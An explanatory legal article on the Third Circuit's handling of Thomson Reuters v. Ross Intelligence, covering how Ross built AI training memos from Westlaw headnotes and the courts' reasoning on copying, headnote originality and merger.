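# The Third Circuit's refusal to rehear Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence

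## The dispute and the law it turns on

On 2 December 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit refused to rehear *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, a copyright case about training an AI system. The court hears federal appeals from Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands. Its refusal leaves in force a 29 September ruling by three of its judges that Ross, a legal-research start-up, had no right to train its search engine on editorial summaries from the database Westlaw. *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Ross's lawyers plan to ask the Supreme Court to take the case.

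The September ruling was the first by a US appeals court on whether AI training can be fair use, the defence that permits some copying without a licence, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. Dozens of similar suits against AI companies are pending, most of them still before trial courts, which is why people with no interest in legal publishing have followed the case. The two sides never agreed on how important it was. When Ross asked for an early appeal, it told the trial court that the case raised "urgent questions" about AI and that a loss would chill innovation, according to the National Law Review's *Court Grants Interlocutory Appeal on AI Fair Use Issue* (2025). In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the three judges that the case was "no more than an ordinary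 copyright case".

### Westlaw and Ross

Thomson Reuters, a media and information company, owns Westlaw, a paid online service that lawyers use to search judicial opinions, statutes, regulations, law journals and treatises. Its co-plaintiff, West Publishing, is one of the private firms that began printing court decisions when the United States had few official reports of them. The Supreme Court put the text of judicial opinions outside copyright in *Banks v. Manchester* (1888), and Thomson Reuters makes no claim to it. The company has registered copyright in three kinds of material that its editors add: the synopsis at the top of an opinion, the headnotes, and Westlaw's index, the Key Number System.

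A headnote is a short summary, written by a Westlaw editor, of one point of law in a judicial opinion. It includes only the facts needed to state the point and leaves out the court's reasoning. Headnotes appear above the opinion, and each links to the passage it summarizes. According to Montgomery-Reeves, editors keep each headnote to 800 characters where possible and generally follow the court's language, but the headnote has to make sense to someone who has not read the opinion. A headnote may therefore be a direct quotation or contain some of Westlaw's own wording, as the law firm Skadden (2023) explained in a note to clients. Much of the case depends on how much of an editor's own work remains in a text that follows the judge's so closely.

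The Key Number System sorts points of law by topic and number and connects headnotes across opinions. Suppose a lawyer needs to know when a landlord may keep a tenant's deposit. She finds an opinion that looks useful and reads its headnotes to see whether the court decided her question. If it did, she clicks through to the passage. She then follows the headnote's key number to other opinions on the same point, including ones that don't contain the words she would have searched for. She will cite the opinions in court, not the headnotes, but she pays Westlaw to get her to the right page quickly. Thomson Reuters has also used the headnotes to train its own software, including an AI-powered search function called WestSearch Plus.

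Ross wanted to give lawyers another way to find relevant case law. Three computer science students at the University of Toronto founded the company after an IBM competition in which teams used the Watson computer on a data problem from an industry of their choice. *Third Circuit Poised to Decide*, by the law firm Stevens & Lee, dates the students' project to 2014, when few lawyers gave AI any thought. Their product let a lawyer type a question in plain language, without the keywords or strings of ANDs and ORs that older tools relied on. It replied with passages from a store of about ten million judicial opinions. It did not write anything itself, unlike generative AI, which produces new text, images or other expression.

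Ross's search engine needed examples to learn which passages answer which questions, so Ross first asked to license Westlaw's content. Thomson Reuters refused because Ross was a competitor, as the trial judge, Stephanos Bibas (2025), recounts in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*. Ross then paid a contractor, LegalEase Solutions, for about 25,000 training memos written using Westlaw headnotes. When Thomson Reuters found out, it sued for copyright infringement and for tortious interference with contract, a claim that someone wrongly disrupted another party's contract. The appeal concerned only the copyright claim. Ross shut down in early 2021 but kept defending the suit.

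### Ownership, copying and fair use

To prove infringement, Thomson Reuters had to show that it owned a valid copyright and that Ross had copied protected parts of the work.

Registration provides much of the proof of ownership. If an owner registers a work before publication or within five years after it, courts presume that the copyright is valid until the other side shows otherwise. Thomson Reuters filed registrations running from 1981 to 2019. Ross could still defeat the presumption by showing that the material lacked originality, the small degree of independent creativity that a work needs for copyright protection.

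To prove copying, a plaintiff must show that the defendant actually used the work and that the copy is substantially similar to it. The plaintiff can prove use with direct evidence, or by showing that the defendant had access to the work and then produced something like it. Only the protected parts of the original count toward substantial similarity, which excludes the text of judicial opinions on Westlaw because Thomson Reuters doesn't own it. Bibas makes the comparison from the viewpoint of an ordinary user of the product, and adds that the less protected matter a work contains, the more similar the copy must be. Most of this was no longer in dispute on appeal, where Ross chose not to dispute that LegalEase and its subcontractor, Morae Global, had copied headnotes, or that Ross was responsible for what they did.

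That left Ross's defence. Copying does not infringe if the use was fair, and the defendant has the burden of showing that it was. Congress wrote the test into section 107 of the Copyright Act (17 U.S.C. § 107). The section offers criticism, news reporting, teaching and research as examples of the uses it has in mind, and then gives four factors for a court to consider:

1. **The purpose and character of the use.** A judge looks at whether the defendant copied for profit or for something like non-profit teaching, and at whether the new use has a further purpose or a different character from the original's. Lawyers call a use that does so transformative.
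2. **The nature of the original work.** A novel or a painting gets stronger protection than a directory or a reference book, since copyright covers expression and leaves facts free.
3. **The amount taken.** This is a matter of proportion to the whole work and also of importance. A few pages can weigh heavily if they are the heart of a book.
4. **The effect on the market for the original, or on its value.** Sales that the owner loses to a market substitute count here, and so can licence fees.

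The statute gives no formula for weighing the factors. Judges consider them together, and one can point to fair use while another points away from it. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Google v. Oracle* (2021) that a jury may have to settle disputed facts, such as what the defendant did or how the market responded, but whether those facts amount to fair use is a question of law for the judge. Much of the procedural history of the Ross case is an argument over whether its disputes are questions of fact or of law.

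### Six years in court

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2020 | Thomson Reuters sues Ross in the federal district court in Delaware |
| 25 September 2023 | Bibas denies most of both sides' requests for summary judgment |
| 11 February 2025 | Bibas revises that ruling and grants Thomson Reuters partial summary judgment |
| 4 April 2025 | Bibas allows an early appeal and postpones the jury trial |
| 17 June 2025 | The Third Circuit agrees to hear the appeal |
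| 11 June 2026 | Three Third Circuit judges hear argument |
| 29 September 2026 | The three judges rule for Thomson Reuters |
| 2 December 2026 | The Third Circuit refuses to rehear the case |

Bibas is an appeals judge on the Third Circuit, the court that later reviewed his work as a trial judge in this case. Under 28 U.S.C. § 291(b), the chief judge of a circuit may temporarily assign an appeals judge to a trial court within the circuit when the public interest calls for it. Chief judges use this power to help trial courts that have too many cases or too few judges. Opinions by such a judge bear the phrase "sitting by designation". Federal law bars a judge from hearing an appeal against his own decision, and Judges Restrepo, Montgomery-Reeves and Bove decided this one.

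Both of Bibas's main rulings were on motions for summary judgment, which ask a court to decide issues without a trial. A court may grant summary judgment only if the parties have no genuine dispute over any fact that matters and the law then requires one side to win. The judge must read the evidence in the light most favourable to the side opposing the motion. Summary judgment avoids a trial when a reasonable jury could reach only one result. It can also be partial, deciding some issues and leaving the others for a jury.

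In 2023 Bibas thought the facts were too unsettled for summary judgment, which courts could grant "only if factual messes have been tidied" (Bibas 2023, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH et al v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*). He sent the main disputes, including originality and fair use, to a jury. But he found as a matter of law that Ross had copied, as LawNext's *Judge Rules Ross Intelligence Copied Westlaw's Headnotes* (2023) reported the same day.

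While preparing for a trial due in August 2024, Bibas studied the materials again and decided that his earlier ruling "had not gone far enough". He postponed the trial and invited both sides to file new motions. A federal judge may revise a ruling of this kind at any time before final judgment. In his second opinion, Bibas held that the headnotes were original and that Ross's use of them was not fair. Bloomberg Law's *Judge Allows Early Appeal of Westlaw AI Fair-Use Decision* (2025) called it the first summary-judgment ruling to reject a fair use defence in an AI-training suit. Thomson Reuters had accused Ross of infringing 21,787 headnotes, the Key Number System and editorial decisions in 500 opinions, but the judgment of infringement was partial and covered 2,243 headnotes.

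Federal appeals courts ordinarily take cases only after a final judgment, so Ross would have had to go through the trial before it could appeal. It asked instead for an interlocutory appeal, which the higher court hears before the trial court has finished. Under 28 U.S.C. § 1292(b), both courts have to agree to this. The trial judge must first certify that the order involves a controlling question of law, that there is substantial ground for difference of opinion about the answer, and that an immediate appeal may end the whole case sooner. The appeals court then decides whether to hear the appeal.

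As evidence that the answer was open to doubt, Ross pointed to the two opinions in its own case, in which the same judge, Bibas, had reached opposite conclusions. *Memorandum Opinion* (Bibas, 2025), which explained his decision to allow the appeal, said that he remained confident in his February ruling but that "the questions here are hard". Thomson Reuters opposed the appeal, but a different set of Third Circuit judges (Phipps, Chung and Smith) granted permission in a short order without reasons, *Thompson Reuters Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit, 2025).

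The questions that went up were not quite the ones Ross had drafted. Ross had proposed asking whether the headnotes fail the originality requirement for want of a "creative spark", and whether it was fair to use 0.076% of Westlaw's headnotes to help train a search engine, as the National Law Review set out. Bibas certified two plainer questions:

1. Are the Westlaw headnotes and the Key Number System original?
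2. Was Ross's use of the headnotes fair use?

Thomson Reuters had to win on both originality and fair use to keep its judgment. Copyright would not protect the headnotes if they were not original, and even if they were, Ross would not be liable if its use of them was fair.

The first question narrowed on appeal. Ross never argued in its briefs that the Key Number System was unoriginal, so the panel treated that point as forfeited and considered only the headnotes. Ross might have hoped for a ruling that the headnotes were unoriginal, which would have ended the claim over the 2,243 headnotes without addressing AI training. The June 2026 hearing gave it little reason to expect one. Ritti and Whitford (2026) report in *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use, not copyrightability* that the judges spent much of the session on whether Ross had built a market substitute for Westlaw and whether its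 use was transformative. They took this as a possible sign that the court would address fair use directly.

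## How Ross turned headnotes into training data

Ross began by paying for a large collection of judicial opinions, which it could search by keyword with open-source software, according to its opening brief in the Third Circuit, *Redacted Page Proof Brief for Appellant*. A keyword search finds passages that contain the user's words, but many of them don't answer the user's question. Ross wanted software that could pick out the ones that did. To train it, the company needed thousands of legal questions, each with passages that a person had already judged to be good or bad answers.

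### Access to Westlaw

Westlaw's headnotes, each linked to a passage, were very close to what Ross needed. But Bibas noted in 2023 that Thomson Reuters does not let customers use Westlaw to develop a competing platform. The company had turned Ross down. Thomson Reuters' *Page Proof Brief for Plaintiffs-Appellees* (2025) says that Ross then tried to get access through another company, whose name does not appear in the public copy, before turning to LegalEase.

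LegalEase, a Westlaw customer, did legal work for other firms on contract. Its subcontractor, Morae Global, helped write the memos, and neither side distinguishes between the two companies' conduct.

LegalEase's contract with Westlaw prohibited using Westlaw data to build a replacement for Westlaw, running software on Westlaw's network, and sharing passwords. Thomson Reuters says LegalEase did all three. According to Bibas, LegalEase wrote memos by hand and, for a time, with the help of a bot that scraped text. Thomson Reuters argues that without the bot and the shared passwords, LegalEase would have had to buy more subscriptions or keep them longer.

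The parties still dispute what Ross knew about these methods. A Ross executive posed as a lawyer in solo practice to see Westlaw's terms of use, and an investor sent the company a copy. Ross answers that much of this evidence dates from well after its dealings with LegalEase, and that it never saw LegalEase's own contract. It also denies specifically instructing LegalEase to use Westlaw. In its appeal brief, Ross says it expected the drafters to use any "reliable" legal database and learned only later that they had worked from headnotes.

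Thomson Reuters's tortious interference claim blames Ross for the breaches. In 2023 Bibas threw out the part about building a competing product, because federal copyright law already covers that kind of harm, and left the parts about the bot and the passwords for trial. LegalEase has settled. LawNext's *Thomson Reuters Tells Appeals Court ROSS's Copying Was Theft, Not Innovation* (2025) reports that LegalEase agreed to a consent judgment and a permanent injunction in a Minnesota federal court two days before Thomson Reuters sued Ross.

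### From headnote to training memo

Ross paid LegalEase $1 million for the roughly 25,000 training memos, or about $40 each. The district court calls them "Bulk Memos". Each had one legal question and four to six passages quoted from judicial opinions, so the set contained 100,000 to 150,000 passages. Drafters graded every passage as great, good, topical or irrelevant, and Montgomery-Reeves writes that a memo needed at least one passage of each grade.

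In its guides for the project, LegalEase told drafters to start from the Key Number System. They opened a topic, looked at the key numbers under it, and wrote a memo for each headnote there. One worked example, on forgery, used a heading with 293 headnotes, which LegalEase counted as 293 possible memos.

Thomson Reuters reproduces another example from the guides, based on an opinion about a replica Spanish galleon built from a used school bus. One of Westlaw's headnotes for the opinion began, "Under Nevada law, abandonment of property may be inferred from acts done". LegalEase told drafters to turn the statement into a question, and gave the result as "May abandonment of property under Nevada Law be inferred from acts done".

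The brief does not reproduce a full memo for this question. The passages in the table are invented to show how a drafter might have completed one.

| Grade | How well the passage answers | Invented passage |
|---|---|---|
| Great | Completely | A court may infer that an owner abandoned his property from what he did, such as leaving it on a neighbour's land for years. |
| Good | Mostly | Abandonment requires an intent to give the property up, which the circumstances may show. |
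| Topical | Somewhat | Abandoned property differs from lost property, whose owner parted with it by accident. |
| Irrelevant | Not at all | A plaintiff who seeks lost profits must prove them with reasonable certainty. |

Ross wanted bad answers as much as good ones, because software trained only on great passages would have had no examples of what to rank low. "You need that wrong answer," Ross's lawyer Mark Davies told the judges at the June hearing, according to the transcript, the Third Circuit's *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (2026).

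Westlaw's editors contributed to a memo like this in two ways. They wrote the headnote sentence that the drafter turned into a question, and they chose the linked passage that the drafter could copy into the memo as the "great" answer. Montgomery-Reeves cites evidence that the great passages were "most frequently" the ones Westlaw had linked. Judges wrote those passages, but an editor had already matched each one to the point of law it supported, and Ross needed that kind of match.

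Ross attributes more of the work to the drafters. Its brief says that headnotes were "an easy way" to frame questions, leaving LegalEase's lawyers to research the answers and grade them by their own judgment. That is plausible for the lower grades, because a headnote links to only one passage and a memo needed at least four, so the drafter had to find the others.

Ross's account of the questions is harder to accept. In 2023 it told Bibas that the headnotes had merely "influence[d]" questions that lawyers wrote themselves. LegalEase told drafters not to just copy and paste headnotes, as Bibas acknowledged in 2025. But in LegalEase's Nevada example, the drafter moves a verb to the front of the sentence and changes almost nothing else. At the June hearing, Montgomery-Reeves asked whether Ross could have written its questions from the same opinions. Davies agreed that it could have, and later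 said the company had been under "huge time pressure".

### From training memo to search result

A ranking program works with numbers, so Ross had to convert the memos into numbers. According to its brief, Ross first removed common words such as "is", "of" and "by", then reduced the remaining words to their dictionary forms, so that "swam" and "swimming" both became "swim". The Nevada question would become something like "abandonment property Nevada law infer act".

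Ross then described each question and passage with 27 numerical measures, which it called features. Some concerned the question, some the passage, and some the relationship between them. Ross wanted measures that could distinguish sentences such as "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog", an example from the brief, which a count of matching words cannot do. It added the drafter's grade as a number from 0 to 3, so each pair, including the one based on the galleon headnote, became a row of numbers.

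Ross used these figures to train LambdaMART, an open-source ranking model. LambdaMART builds many small decision trees, each correcting mistakes in the ranking that the earlier ones produced. With enough examples, the model finds combinations of measures that tend to go with a high grade and can apply them to new questions. Ross's lawyer told the trial court that the company used 80% of the memos for the initial training and 20% to check the results later. He also said Ross had discarded some memos, but Bibas concluded that the company had used practically all of them.

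Suppose a user of the finished product asks whether someone can lose a boat by leaving it on another person's land. A keyword search first pulls a set of passages from Ross's store of opinions, and the trained model then scores and ranks them. Within milliseconds the user sees a list of quotations from judges, and the best one may come from an opinion that no LegalEase drafter opened. The list contains no headnotes, and Ross says the model did not keep the wording of the memos either.

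At the hearing, Davies agreed with Montgomery-Reeves that this was not generative AI, though he said that the term has no technical meaning and that Ross could have made its software write answers. He said the founders chose quotations to avoid giving users invented law. He also told the judges that Ross had used the same fundamental technology as ChatGPT. Ross's brief does describe using neural language models to capture the meaning of a question, but LambdaMART, which ranked the passages, is a set of decision trees, not a neural network.

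Users never saw the memos, but Ross made copies of them. It stored them on its servers, loaded them into its machine-learning system, sent another copy to a different server, and made more on employees' computers. Thomson Reuters gave this account to the trial court, and Bibas noted in 2023 that Ross did not contest it. If a memo question copied protected text, Ross copied that text again each time it duplicated the memo, so it could be directly liable even though LegalEase wrote the memos. Whether copying at this stage was transformative is a separate dispute.

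### How the district court found copying

Similarity between a memo question and a headnote does not prove that one came from the other, because both may resemble the same judicial opinion, which anyone may copy. Bibas therefore had to compare the question, headnote and opinion, and he got the material to do so from Ross's own expert, Barbara Frederiksen-Cross.

She paired each of the roughly 25,000 memo questions with the most similar headnote, then paired that headnote with the most similar passage in the opinion. On a scale of one to five, she rated how closely the question matched the headnote and how closely the headnote matched the opinion. In 3,384 instances, she found that the question closely matched the headnote and that the headnote was not a verbatim or near-verbatim copy of the opinion. Thomson Reuters relied on 2,830 of these. The parties disagreed about whether valid copyrights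 still covered the other 554.

In 2023 Bibas did not think these ratings settled the matter. He held that some copying had occurred, partly because LegalEase admitted copying at least parts of headnotes. But Ross argued that 1,019 of the questions were nearly identical to the opinions, and Bibas left a jury to decide whether the similarity came from the judges' words or the editors'. He also excluded 1,623 headnotes that Thomson Reuters had not identified when he ordered it to list what Ross had copied.

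By 2025 he had changed his mind on both points. He let the 1,623 headnotes back in because Ross had filed its expert's report the same day Thomson Reuters filed its list, too late for Thomson Reuters to use the report. He then went through the batch himself, one headnote at a time.

The headnotes and questions are under seal, so Bibas made up an example to show his method, using a passage from a Supreme Court opinion on originality. The opinion says that an original work "possesses at least some minimal degree of creativity". His imaginary headnote and question both shorten this to "has some minimal degree of creativity" and add the phrase "for copyright purposes". A drafter who had read only the opinion would be unlikely to make the same small changes as Westlaw's editor. Since everyone agreed that LegalEase had access to Westlaw and used it for the memos, Bibas treated a question that looked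 more like the headnote than like the opinion as strong evidence of copying.

Bibas found 2,243 headnotes for which the evidence of copying was so clear that no reasonable juror could deny it. In each, the headnote's language closely tracked the memo question but not the opinion. This largely answers Ross's objection about the common source, because Bibas left the less obvious cases, 587 of the 2,830, for trial. His list of the 2,243 is also sealed, so the public cannot check whether the Nevada headnote is on it.

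The finding covers about 9% of the memos. Because it rests on the wording of the questions, Bibas did not have to decide whether Ross also infringed by reusing Westlaw's links between headnotes and passages. He declined to rule on another 5,367 headnotes. Thomson Reuters argued that Ross had conceded those by leaving them off a list of near-verbatim quotations from opinions. Bibas replied that the omission might show how the headnotes differed from the opinions, but not whether the memo questions had copied them.

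LegalEase had also sent Ross two sets of Westlaw material, and the claims over them remain open. One was a list of 91 legal topics from the Key Number System. Ross says it considered these when drawing up 38 topics of its own for an experiment it later abandoned. The other was 500 opinions with Westlaw's headnotes and key numbers attached, which Ross says it never used.

Ross did not contest the copying or its responsibility for it on appeal, so the panel did not need to repeat Bibas's comparison or decide how closely Ross had supervised its contractor.

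## Whether a headnote can be copyrighted

By the time the case reached the Third Circuit, Ross no longer denied that its contractors had copied headnotes. It argued that the headnotes could not be copyrighted. No one can own the copyright in a judge's words, and Westlaw tells its editors to generally follow the judge's wording. Ross claimed that without those words, too little of a headnote remains to count as anyone's writing. Thomson Reuters replied that an editor who decides what to say about an opinion, and how to say it, is an author even when much of the phrasing comes from the judge.

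### Who can own words about the law

Ross's opening brief relied on the line "no one can own the law" from *Georgia v. Public.Resource.Org*, a 2020 Supreme Court decision. Georgia's official code prints notes under each statute, including summaries of court decisions that applied it. A private company drafted the notes for a state commission. The state sued Public.Resource.Org, a non-profit that publishes legal materials online, for posting the code with its notes.

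Georgia lost by five votes to four. Under the Court's rule, officials who can speak with the force of law, such as judges and legislators, cannot be the "author" of anything they write as part of their official duties. The Court treated the commission as an arm of the legislature, so nobody owned a copyright in the notes. Public.Resource.Org later supported Ross in the Third Circuit, in a brief with the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (2025), two library associations, the Internet Archive and Public Knowledge.

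The rule depends on who wrote the text, and Westlaw's editors have no power to make law. The Supreme Court had drawn the same line in 1888. It ruled on the opinions themselves in *Banks v. Manchester*, and about a month later, in *Callaghan v. Myers*, it upheld a law reporter's copyright in the material he had added to volumes of Illinois opinions, including headnotes. Thomson Reuters points out that the majority in the Georgia case cited *Callaghan* with approval, and that the dissenters wrote that "all agree" headnotes are protectable. The American National Standards Institute (2025) and six other standards organizations supported Thomson Reuters on this point, arguing that the rule against owning government edicts does not cover privately written works on legal subjects. These organizations have their own interest in the question because governments often adopt privately written technical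 standards into law.

Thomson Reuters is right about the rule but overstates Ross's disagreement with it. It accuses Ross of ignoring what the Supreme Court has said about headnotes, but Ross cites *Callaghan* in its brief and accepts that a reporter's explanatory materials are copyrightable.

*Callaghan* doesn't settle this case, however, because it concerned whole volumes, and the Court decided it a century before making clear that hard work alone doesn't earn a copyright. Later cases in which West's rivals conceded that headnotes were protected, or removed them before copying the rest, don't settle it either, because the courts didn't rule on the question. These cases establish that a headnote is the kind of writing copyright can cover, but they leave open whether a particular headnote, perhaps one sentence long and mostly in the judge's words, contains enough of the editor's own expression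 to be protected.

### How much creativity is enough

The test for whether a headnote can be copyrighted comes from *Feist v. Rural* (1991), a dispute over telephone directories. Rural, a Kansas telephone company, refused to license its white pages to Feist, which published directories for larger areas. Feist copied more than a thousand listings anyway, and it won the case. The facts resemble those in Ross's case.

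The Supreme Court held that copyright requires an author to create a work independently and with at least a minimal degree of creativity, regardless of the effort involved. Nobody can own a fact, because nobody creates one. A census taker, for example, finds a population figure and writes it down. A collection of facts can still qualify if the compiler used some creativity in choosing or arranging them, but the copyright then covers only the choice and arrangement, and anyone may reuse the facts. Rural's alphabetical list of everyone in its area was not creative enough to qualify.

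The Court also called the required level of creativity "extremely low" and wrote that a creative spark is enough, "no matter how crude, humble or obvious". This part of the opinion favors Thomson Reuters, which cites decisions that protected product labels, used-car valuations and one publisher's choice of which baseball cards counted as premium.

Ross's supporters liken headnotes to the telephone listings. Next-Generation Legal Research and Technology Platforms (2025), a group of six developers of legal-research tools that includes Free Law Project and Paxton AI, argued that an editor does not create the point of law in a headnote any more than a census taker creates the population. Stanford Law School's *Juelsgaard Clinic Urges Court to Protect Innovation in Legal Search* (2025), from the clinic that wrote the group's brief, describes individual headnotes as "by definition almost completely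 unoriginal". Meeker (2025), a copyright-licensing lawyer, also argued in her own brief that headnotes lack enough creative spark for copyright.

The six developers also argue that creativity would ruin a headnote, because readers want the court's holding, not the editor's interpretation of it. They cite *Southco v. Kanebridge* (2004), in which the full Third Circuit denied copyright protection to a hardware maker's part numbers. Samuel Alito, then a judge on that court, wrote that any creativity in the numbering would have defeated the system.

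But a part number has only one correct form once the numbering rules are fixed, while two good editors can summarize the same page accurately in sentences that share few words. Thomson Reuters compares its editors to journalists and textbook writers, who must be accurate but still own their work, and it cites an 1884 decision that protected a photograph. The developers' argument is better when the judge has already stated the point in a short, clear sentence, because the editor then has little to do except repeat it.

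### The editor as sculptor

Bibas answered this question differently in his two opinions. In 2023 he considered headnotes one at a time and did not think the case law on compilations described them well. He reasoned that the strength of each headnote's copyright depended on how much it overlapped with the judicial opinion. The parties disagreed about how Westlaw's editors wrote headnotes and how closely the headnotes followed the judges' words, so he left originality to a jury.

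By 2025 Judge Bibas had concluded that a headnote's overlap with the opinion did not decide whether it was original. He held that the headnotes together are a compilation, and that Thomson Reuters's choices in selecting and arranging them "easily" meet the *Feist* standard. He also held that each headnote is copyrightable by itself, comparing the editor to a sculptor. A raw block of marble is not copyrightable, but a sculpture is, because the sculptor chooses what to cut away and what to leave. An editor similarly reduces a long opinion to one point of law by "chiseling away the surrounding mass." By this reasoning, even a headnote that quotes the opinion word for word is original, because the editor chose which words to quote.

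Bibas's second holding gives Thomson Reuters much more protection than the first. A copyright in a compilation covers the selection and arrangement of its items, so a rival who takes scattered items might not infringe it. If every headnote is a separate work, copying one is enough to infringe. Ross told the appeals court that this was not a compilation case and that selection and arrangement were a distraction. Thomson Reuters replied that Ross had told Bibas the opposite, that compilation was the only issue.

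Ross objected to the sculptor comparison in its brief, and the Next-Generation Legal Research and Technology Platforms criticised it in more detail. They argued that the judge is the sculptor and that the opinion is the finished statue, not raw marble, full of detail the judge carved on purpose. In their comparison, the editor is like an artist who faithfully copies parts of a statue that already belongs to the public, choosing the parts that anyone trained in art would notice. That work may be laborious, but under *Feist* labour does not count towards copyright protection.

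This objection is convincing for verbatim headnotes. A sculptor makes a statue that wasn't already in the marble, but an editor who copies a sentence from an opinion has only chosen it. If choosing a sentence were enough to own it, a student could claim copyright in passages of a library book by highlighting them. Bibas's position is also hard to reconcile with *Feist*, which lets a compiler own the selection but not the things selected.

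Judge Bibas's comparison of a headnote editor to a sculptor made little difference to the result, because he did not grant Thomson Reuters judgment on any verbatim headnote. When a headnote is identical to the opinion, a matching memo question could have come from either. The 2,243 headnotes on which Thomson Reuters won all differ from the opinions, so their originality can rest on the editors' wording, without the sculptor comparison.

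Ross cited *Satava v. Lowry* (2003), in which the Ninth Circuit held that a glass artist could not stop others from making lifelike jellyfish in clear glass, because nature had determined most of the sculptures' appearance. Ross argued that a judge's opinion likewise determines most of what a headnote says. Thomson Reuters answered in a footnote that the case concerned jellyfish and "not editorial works". That objection is odd, because Thomson Reuters had won in the district court partly on a comparison between writing headnotes and sculpting marble.

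### Three headnotes for one sentence

An example makes the positions easier to compare. Suppose an opinion contains this sentence: "A landlord who sends no list of damage within thirty days may not keep any part of the deposit." The table shows three headnotes an editor might write for it.

| Headnote | Ross and its supporters | Bibas in 2023 | Thomson Reuters |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Verbatim:** the same sentence | The judge's words, so nothing to own | Weakest claim, because the overlap is complete | Outside this appeal, though the choice of sentence is part of its selection |
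| **Lightly edited:** "A landlord who fails to itemize damage within thirty days forfeits the whole deposit." | Trivial changes to public text | Weak claim, for a jury to assess | Original in its wording |
| **Freely written:** "A tenant who damaged the property still recovers the full deposit if the landlord misses the thirty-day deadline." | An accurate report of a fact, with few other ways to put it | Strongest claim | Original in its wording |

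Bibas in 2025 would have called all three original.

The lightly edited headnote is the difficult case. Its author replaced a few ordinary words with legal ones ("itemize", "forfeits") without changing the rule. Ritti and Whitford report that Ross's lawyer, Mark Davies, argued at the June hearing that "trivial" departures from a judge's language don't satisfy the originality requirement. Some precedent supported his argument. In *Matthew Bender v. West* (1998), which West lost, the Second Circuit considered what West had added to opinions in its printed reports, such as case captions, lawyers' details and later history, and found the changes "obvious, typical, and lacking even minimal creativity".

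Ross's own expert made that argument hard to apply here. She classed the headnotes in the disputed batch as neither verbatim nor near-verbatim copies of the opinions, and Thomson Reuters complains that Ross's appeal brief never mentions this. By her account, then, these headnotes differ from the opinions by more than a swapped word or two. Outsiders can't check how much they differ because the headnotes are under seal.

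As a fallback, Ross argued that any copyright in a headnote is "thin", so only a virtually identical text infringes it. The Ninth Circuit takes this approach to works with little protected matter. Bibas did not adopt that test by name, but he applied the idea behind it by granting judgment only where a memo question tracked the headnote very closely. On his approach, a rival who thoroughly reworked the lightly edited headnote above would probably be safe, but one who only turned it into a question would not.

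### What the editors decide

Ross based much of its argument on Westlaw's instructions to its editors. It told the Third Circuit that headnotes "parrot" opinions, that editors do not "add to or amend substance", and that the first rule for writing headnotes forbids independent thought or judgment. Ross said industry conventions dictate any departure from the judge's words. It also drew this last point from *Matthew Bender*, where the court held that a selection is unprotected if industry standards would lead any compiler to the same one.

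Thomson Reuters answered that Ross had offered no evidence of an industry convention, only Westlaw's internal manuals, and that those manuals show more than one way to write a headnote for the same passage. The question did not arise in *Matthew Bender*, because the rival had removed the headnotes before copying. Thomson Reuters also had sworn statements from Laurie Oliver, who manages its editing of US cases, and says Ross never rebutted them. She described decisions about which concepts in an opinion deserve a headnote, how many headnotes to write, which passage to link to each, and where each belongs in the index.

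The linking of headnotes to passages in an opinion is probably the best evidence of selection, because the judge who wrote the opinion had no part in it. Thomson Reuters argues that LegalEase copied these links too, but Bibas based his finding of infringement on the headnotes' wording.

To show that the wording of its headnotes is original, Thomson Reuters put one in its brief beside the passage it summarizes. The passage slowly discusses the difference between a "cause of action" and a "right of action", with many quotations from old Virginia cases. The headnote defines both terms in one sentence. Part of that sentence, including the phrase "first comes to a right to bring", comes almost word for word from an 1888 decision that the court was quoting. The rest is the editor's digest. Thomson Reuters presumably chose a favourable example, and even this one is partly old judicial language.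 But nobody could produce the whole headnote by copying a sentence from the passage, and *Feist* requires only a spark of creativity.

The panel agreed with Thomson Reuters and held that the headnotes are copyrightable. Montgomery-Reeves wrote that "the undisputed evidence reflects that Thomson Reuters's materials possess a creative spark". Her description of the editing guidelines gives each side some support. Ross stressed the instruction to follow the court's language, but editors must also pick out an opinion's "most important points" and make each headnote stand on its own. Both tasks require deciding what matters and what a reader new to the case needs to know. Ritti and Whitford reported that Davies's account of how the editors work had also failed to convince the judges at the hearing.

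The word "undisputed" matters because in 2023 Bibas had wanted a jury to decide how original the headnotes were, and the parties never agreed on that. Under *Feist*, though, a court only has to find some creativity. Once Bibas and then the panel put the question that way, a jury had nothing left to decide about the originality of these headnotes. The amount of creativity comes up again in the second fair use factor.

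### Whether a point of law has only a few wordings

Ross also relied on the merger doctrine, an argument that could succeed even if every headnote were original. Copyright protects the way an author expresses an idea, but not the idea itself. When an idea can be expressed in only one or a few ways, the expression merges with the idea, and courts protect neither because owning the expression would amount to owning the idea.

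Ross argued that headnotes have merged with the law they state, that a competitor would struggle to write alternatives, and that copyright would give Thomson Reuters a monopoly on the law. The Next-Generation Legal Research and Technology Platforms developed this argument, conceding that there is sometimes more than one way to say the same thing, especially for a writer willing to engage in "verbal gymnastics". But a Westlaw editor, they argued, has to state one specific point from one opinion in a sentence or two without altering it. Small changes in wording matter to legal readers, so the editor has to stay close to the judge's text, and few natural sentences fit all those limits. The Platforms compared such a headnote to a recipe that contains only directions for making a dish, which copyright does not protect.

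Bibas rejected the merger defence in one sentence, writing that "there are many ways to express points of law from judicial opinions". He also rejected a related defence, *scènes à faire*, which covers stock elements that a type of work can hardly avoid, such as the damsel in distress in a historical romance. He wrote that nothing about an opinion requires anyone to reduce it to Thomson Reuters's headnotes.

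The two sides are partly talking about different ideas. If the idea is a general rule, such as that a landlord who misses a deadline loses the deposit, a writer can put it in dozens of ways, but far fewer sentences can express exactly what one court held, with its conditions and in its terms. Bibas's answer fits the general rule. The developers say he misunderstood how the doctrine applies to these facts, and he did not explain why the broader description of the idea was right.

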